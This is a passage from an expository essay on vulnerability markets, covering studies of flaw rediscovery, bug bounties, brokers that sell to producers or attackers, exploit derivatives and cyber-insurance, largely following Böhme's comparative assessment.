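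Rescorla argued that even if attackers eventually found every flaw, later damage would be preferable to damage now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure would be worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker were at least about 12% more costly than discovery by a researcher.

Rescorla acknowledged that his data were poor, and better data changed the result. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced 140 vulnerabilities through the source code of OpenBSD, a different system from the FreeBSD that Rescorla studied, to find when each one entered. Of these, 87 were already present in the version they started with. Reports of those older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. The decline was slow, since the median older flaw survived for at least 2.6 years.

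OpenBSD was a favourable case because its developers were known for their attention to security. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching, so some of the decline may reflect fading interest. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from Firefox. They concluded that both programs had become more secure with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

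Rediscovery is easier to observe directly. Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), checked whether people credited together for a vulnerability in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 had found it independently. At least two people had independently found 14 of the 182 credited vulnerabilities, or 7.7%. In one case the second report came nine days after the first, and in another more than two years later. The true share is probably higher, because this method counts only people who reported before the fix came out and whom Microsoft chose to credit.

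Later studies used more data but had trouble defining what counts as a rediscovery. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) first counted merged records in Chrome's bug tracker as duplicates. They revised their figures after the blog Cybersecpolitics (2017) objected that a merge does not show that two people found the same bug. Their Lawfare account of the revision, *What You See Is What You Get*, gives a rediscovery rate of 6% to 9% for Chrome, depending on the time window, while the revised paper's summary gives 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android and 12.7% overall.

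Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, cleaned the records more carefully, counting only reports by different people. They covered about 25,000 reports for Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and 6,000 for Firefox. Their shares, combined with the average time to a fix, give a rough daily rate of rediscovery. The last column applies the waiting model to that rate, with the reward rising by $24 a day.

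| Releases | Share rediscovered | Average days to fix | Rough rate per day | Tester waits for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 8.6% | 81 | 0.11% | about $21,500 |
| Chromium, development | 4.3% | 12 | 0.35% | about $6,800 |
| Firefox, stable | 9.3% | 74 | 0.13% | about $18,200 |
| Firefox, development | 12.4% | 103 | 0.13% | about $18,800 |

Rescorla was wrong to treat rediscovery as negligible, at least for popular software, and the evidence now favours a slow decline in the supply of old vulnerabilities. His inequality is harder to dismiss, because at 0.11% a day the chance of rediscovery is about a third after one year and 70% after three, still below the 83% in the example above. Even these figures may be too high. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month, so the rate probably falls later. These records also cover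 people who reported bugs, not attackers, and Atefi and colleagues found significant differences between the types of vulnerability that outside testers report and those that attackers exploit.

C_pub has changed most. Rescorla wrote that automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive, and browsers now update automatically. If faster updates cut the public damage in the example from $10 million to $1 million, disclosure is worthwhile once p is above a third. The case for finding vulnerabilities is therefore fairly good where fixes reach users quickly and weak for devices that nobody updates. It is strongest before release, when the producer can fix a flaw without exposing any users.

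### Fixed prices and open exchanges

At the same rates, a rising reward would be slow to produce reports. A tester with a typical flaw in a stable browser release would hold out for roughly $20,000, which would take more than two years to reach at $24 a day. Fear of competition would make her report early only if the bug were unusually easy to find, or if she had just used a new technique that others were about to try. In practice, resets, impatience and the wish for credit would shorten the wait, but in the model competition alone appears too weak to do so.

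Most of the bug bounties that producers adopted pay a fixed price for each level of severity. Ozment allowed for a constant reward as a variant of his scheme. A constant reward gives testers no reason to wait, and producers can still raise it when they want more reports, as Google did in 2024. But it does not rise automatically when reports stop. Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, considered this adjustment the auction's main strength as a measure of security, because a high price attracts more people to search, so a price that stays high is better evidence that the software is secure. Many bounty programs also let the producer judge severity and duplicates, which Schechter wanted a third party to do.

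WabiSabiLabi, a Swiss company, opened an online exchange in July 2007 that reversed the roles in the auction. It checked vulnerabilities that researchers submitted, published short descriptions and let approved buyers bid against each other. With one seller and many buyers, the price reflected what the flaw was worth to the keenest buyer, who might not be the producer, rather than what it had cost to find. A detailed description could help other people find the flaw themselves, while a vague one left bidders guessing what they were buying. Ozment's design avoids this problem because only the third party and the producer see a report.

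## Brokers, exploit derivatives and insurance compared with bounties

By 2005 the term "vulnerability market" could mean a producer's reward, an auction, a subscription service or an insurance policy. These have different buyers and sell different things, so an argument for one often has little bearing on another. Rainer Böhme, then at Dresden's technical university, tried to distinguish them in *Vulnerability markets*, the summary of a talk he gave at a hackers' congress that year. He described the trade in vulnerability information as "neither structured nor liquid".

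In the comparison he published in 2006, Böhme separated bug challenges (his name for bug bounties), bug auctions, vulnerability brokers, exploit derivatives and cyber-insurance. He judged them by four criteria:

- Information: whether prices tell people in advance how secure a product is.
- Incentives: whether the market pays people to find flaws and write safer software.
- Risk balancing: whether firms can use it to protect themselves against large losses.
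- Efficiency: whether trading is cheap, frequent and open, with little risk that the other side fails to pay.

Bounties and auctions provide good incentives but no protection against losses. Böhme also found that their rewards can misrepresent how secure a product is. Suppose a tester finds two vulnerabilities on the same day in a product with a rising reward. She reports one, the reward drops, and she holds the other back until the reward has risen again. Until then the reward is low however secure the product is, and a cautious customer who relied on it would have to stop using the product for critical work. Böhme also doubted that rewards would ever match what was at stake in hospitals or banks. Mozilla was then paying $500 for a remotely exploitable vulnerability.

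### Brokers that sell warnings

A vulnerability broker buys reports from the people who find flaws and sells the information to its clients. Early brokers included iDefense, TippingPoint and Digital Armaments. Some clients were software producers that wanted to fix their products, and others were companies that wanted to protect their systems before a fix came out. *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (Financial Cryptography, 2006) quotes Böhme as saying that a year's subscription cost more than ten times the reward for one report. At ten times the reward, a broker that buys 50 reports at $1,000 each would cover the cost of the reports with five clients paying $10,000 each.

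Prices rose for important targets. Schneier, in *Business Models for Discovering Security Vulnerabilities*, quotes a report that iDefense offered $8,000 to each of the first six researchers to find holes in Windows Vista or the newest Internet Explorer, and up to $4,000 more for code that exploited them. Gleg, a small Moscow company, found flaws itself and charged a few dozen corporate customers more than $10,000 each for the details.

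Böhme rated brokers below bounties. The public learns nothing from a private sale, and criminals have a reason to subscribe to a broker because they would get a steady supply of unfixed flaws.

### Why a broker gains from a leak

Even a broker with only honest clients may have a reason to misuse the vulnerabilities it buys. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compared a broker with CERT, a clearing house that took voluntary reports and warned everyone for free. The model has one vulnerability and four participants: an honest finder, an attacker, the software's users, and an intermediary, which is either the broker or the clearing house. The broker sets its reward and subscription fee, and the others then decide how hard to search and whether to subscribe.

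Let a be the probability that the finder discovers the vulnerability during the product's life, and b the probability that the attacker does. Each discovery is equally likely to happen at any time in that life, so the finder discovers it first with probability a(1 − b/2), and the attacker with probability b(1 − a/2).

If the broker handles a report responsibly, a subscription helps only when the attacker would later have found the same flaw, which has probability ab/2. If the broker leaks the report after warning its subscribers, the attacker can use every flaw the finder reports, and a subscription prevents a loss with probability a(1 − b/2). With a and b both at 40%, these probabilities are 8% and 32%. A firm that would lose $100,000 in an attack would therefore pay up to $8,000 to a responsible broker and up to $32,000 to one that leaks.

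Users in the model differ in how much they could lose, but the broker charges them all the same fee. The broker earns the most by setting a fee that only the third of users with the most at stake will pay, which leaves the other two-thirds without protection.

Kannan and Telang illustrate the model with a maximum loss of 100 and a search-cost parameter of 6. With those values, and assuming nobody finds flaws without effort, their formulas give the following results.

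| Intermediary | Reward paid | Chance that the attacker is first | Average loss per user, including fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free clearing house, no rewards | 0 | 42% | 13.9 |
| Broker that leaks | 7.9 | 22% | 19.0 |
| Broker that does not leak | 1.7 | 37% | 12.9 |
| Free clearing house that pays rewards | 6.4 | 25% | 8.4 |

The leaking broker's reward makes the finder search harder, which discourages the attacker and nearly halves his chance of finding the vulnerability first. Users are still 37% worse off than with a clearing house that receives no reports, because reports that would have done no harm now lead to attacks on non-subscribers, and the broker takes much of the subscribers' benefit in fees. Kannan and Telang found that an unregulated broker does worse than the clearing house for almost all parameter values in the model.

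A broker that cannot leak does better than the unpaid clearing house, but only while voluntary reports are scarce. With the same values, the unpaid clearing house does better once each side has more than about a 12% chance of finding the flaw without trying, because the broker is then charging for many reports that would have arrived for free. The best arrangement in the model is a publicly funded clearing house that pays for reports and warns everyone. It remains the best even when the cost of the rewards is included, which raises the average loss from 8.4 to 10.8.

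The model shows that a broker has a motive to leak, but it is not evidence that any broker did. It assumes a monopoly and no penalty for leaking. Kannan and Telang noted that brokers faced no legal liability for leaks at the time, but a broker that depended on producers and repeat clients would have had a reputation to lose. The model also assumes that every user acts on a free warning, which favors the clearing house.

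### Brokers that sell to attackers

Later brokers found clients who wanted to use vulnerabilities, which removed the need for a leak. In 2015 Zerodium advertised a million dollars for a way to break into Apple's iOS. Another broker, Exodus Intelligence, published a price list for flaws in software from Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Adobe, and sellers who kept quiet could earn a quarterly bonus. As Fortune (2016) explained, once the producer learns of a flaw, it can fix it and make the exploit useless. These clients therefore lose what they paid for if the flaw is fixed or blocked, which is what an early broker's clients wanted.

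Secrecy also explains some of the gap between prices. In December 2005, Russian groups were selling an exploit for the Windows Metafile flaw for $4,000, according to a Kaspersky analyst quoted in Financial Cryptography. Two or three groups were offering it to anyone who paid, so $4,000 was the price of one copy. A seller who offers an exploit to only one buyer has to charge more to make up for the copies they can't sell to others.

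Court cases occasionally reveal what brokers pay. Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the United States and its allies. CyberScoop reports that he admitted taking at least eight exploits or exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker. A statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* puts the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, or an average of at most about $500,000 each. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million plus cryptocurrency, a house and other property, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

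These exploits were stolen and the original owner still had copies, so an honest seller with an exclusive exploit might have got more. Williams accepted that his employer lost about $35 million (Help Net Security, *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets*, 2026), nearly nine times the most he could have been paid. SecurityWeek reports that court documents suggest the buyer was Operation Zero, which offers tens of millions for phone exploits. According to Uren (2025), Operation Zero claims to resell to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

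A producer cannot easily outbid such buyers for every flaw, but it also pays for many flaws that no government would want.

### How an exploit derivative works

Böhme preferred a market in exploit derivatives, which are tradable contracts whose payout depends on whether someone finds a vulnerability by a set date. Nobody has to sell the vulnerability itself. His example was ssh, a program for logging in to other computers. Put in dollars, one contract pays $100 on 30 June if there is an exploit that gives a remote attacker full control of a stated version, and a paired contract pays $100 if there is none.

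An exchange can sell a pair of exploit derivatives for $100, one paying $100 if a program is broken by a set date and the other paying $100 if it isn't. The exchange takes no risk, because exactly one of them will pay. Traders then buy and sell the two contracts separately. If the "broken" contract trades at $10, the "secure" one trades at about $90, and the implied chance of an exploit is about 10%. Traders' real estimate may be a little lower, because people who want protection will pay more than the fair price for it.

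In 2016, the security researcher who blogs as sirdarckcat described in detail how people might use these contracts. One of his characters looks after websites for about 100 small businesses and has to update them all when a flaw appears. Suppose an emergency update costs him $5,000, and he buys 50 "broken" contracts for $500. If a flaw appears, the contracts pay out $5,000, which covers the update, so his total cost is $500 whether or not there is a flaw.

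A tester who has found a vulnerability buys "broken" contracts before reporting it. If she can buy 200 at an average of $15, she pays $3,000 and collects $20,000, and can also claim the producer's bounty. Her buying raises the price, which warns other traders before she reports anything.

Unlike a bounty, exploit derivatives also let a tester make money when she finds nothing. If a careful search convinces her that the risk is only 2%, a "secure" contract is worth $98 to her and costs $90. Her purchases push down the risk implied by the price. The price therefore reflects unsuccessful searches, whereas a bounty that gets no reports may have attracted no testers. Producers could buy "secure" contracts to show confidence in their own software, or pay their developers partly in them.

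### Objections to derivatives

The price is informative only if enough people trade, and a finder can win only what others are prepared to lose. Sirdarckcat's answer is a market maker, a trader who always offers to buy and sell. But a market maker risks trading with people who already have an exploit. Suppose she sells contracts for $12 that pay $100 if the product is broken, and the chance of that is 10% when the buyer has no exploit. She expects to gain $2 from each ordinary buyer and loses $88 to each buyer who has an exploit, so she loses money on average if more than one buyer in 45 has one. At $20 she could tolerate one in nine, but people seeking protection would then pay twice the fair price. Splitting the trade among many products and versions would leave even fewer traders in each market.

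Traders may also disagree about whether a flaw counts. Böhme wanted a trusted third party to test exploits when the contract ends and publish any that work, so that anyone could check the decision. Publishing them guards against cheating but exposes users unless a fix is already out. Sirdarckcat suggested a standard test machine with a hidden file for the attacker to capture, and hiring referees for harder cases. He also considered tying the payout to an outside measure, such as whether the producer paid a bounty above $3,000, though a producer could get around this by paying $2,999.

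False rumours, such as a forged security announcement, could move prices. Sirdarckcat replied that traders who checked the announcement could profit by betting against it. People who hold their contracts until the end are safe provided the referee isn't fooled. He did not think freelance testers who traded on their own discoveries would normally break insider-trading rules, since most owe no duty to other traders, but employees might.

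In *Exploit Derivatives & National Security*, Schwalb thought a market in exploit derivatives could help predict and prevent attacks, but argued that the law would have to change first, including by adding a statutory safe harbour for a pilot market. One of his concerns, as sirdarckcat describes it, was that American producers could use copyright and trade-secret law to keep flaws secret. The spread of bounties has weakened that concern, except where producers still try to silence researchers.

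Planted bugs are the most serious danger. A developer could buy "broken" contracts, add a flaw and have a friend report it. Sirdarckcat replied that "broken" contracts for poorly supervised software would already be expensive, leaving little profit, and that holders of "secure" contracts would have a reason to inspect new code. The first reply works least well for the most trusted software. If its "broken" contracts cost $1 each, a developer could turn $1,000 into $100,000 by buying 1,000 of them, and only the project's code review could prevent it. He also mentions a better safeguard, which is to count only flaws in long-standing code. The developer would then have to plant the bug long before knowing what the contracts would cost.

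### Insurance and shared flaws

Cyber-insurance pays a firm for its losses from a security breach. The insurer inspects the firm's systems and charges more if they are risky, so insecure software becomes more expensive to use. Firms then have a reason to pay more for secure software, even if they cannot judge its security themselves.

When Böhme wrote, few insurers offered such policies, and he blamed this partly on losses that hit many clients at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. Expected claims are $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will total $2 million or less in more than 99% of years. If all the clients run the same program and one flaw hits them all, there are no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million of claims in the other.

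Clients who share a flaw have the same expected loss as independent clients, but the insurer has to hold far more money in reserve to cover them. If holding reserves costs 8% a year, each independent client needs to pay about $1,160, and each client who shares a flaw about $9,000. Insurers can limit payouts or refuse to cover widespread attacks, but then clients lose protection where they may need it most. Böhme also mentioned that claims are difficult to prove, the value of data is uncertain and the law is unclear.

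A derivative pays whether or not the holder has suffered a loss, so the holder does not have to prove one. This also makes it imprecise protection, because it may pay a firm that nobody attacked and pays nothing to one that lost money through a stolen password. Böhme believed that derivatives and insurance could complement each other, and a reader of Financial Cryptography asked how. One answer is that an insurer could buy "broken" contracts on the programs its clients share. In the example above, it would need contracts paying $100 million, so other traders would have to be willing to lose that much.

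### Böhme's verdict and the markets that grew

This is roughly Böhme's assessment in words. The last two entries for brokers describe how they work, because his arguments against them were about information and incentives.

| Market | Information | Incentives | Risk balancing | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounties and bug auctions | Lower bound only, poor when reports are frequent | Good | None | Depends on the producer, who bears most of the cost |
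| Brokers | None for the public | Questionable | Warnings but no compensation | Can operate without the producer |
| Exploit derivatives | Good and timely | Good | Good | Good if enough people trade |
| Cyber-insurance | Good but less timely | Good | Good | Reduced by high transaction costs |

He concluded that derivatives and insurance were both acceptable, with derivatives better as a timely indicator, and that existing bounties and brokers were not the best solutions available. He called this a qualitative assessment and a starting point for discussion. The assessment compares working businesses with a market that existed only in theory, and the problem of trading against people who hold exploits suggests that he overestimated how much trading there would be.

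The markets that grew are mostly the ones he ranked lower. Bounties have become normal practice, and brokers sell to governments. Insurers do sell cyber policies, but derivatives seem not to have developed much beyond the brief experiments by BeeWise and Consensus Point that sirdarckcat dates to 2011.

Nobody has much reason to pay for setting up an exploit derivative market, because its main product is a public price that anyone can read without trading. By contrast, a producer that pays a bounty receives a report it can act on, and a broker's client receives information that others lack.

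How bounties compare with the alternatives also depends on the criteria. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs*, published in 2024, rates bounties above both security testing during development and government purchases of vulnerabilities. It judges how well each approach finds flaws and whether disclosure is attractive, legal and trustworthy. Bounties do well on those criteria, but the criteria do not include protection against losses or a price that measures security, both of which Böhme found lacking in bounties.
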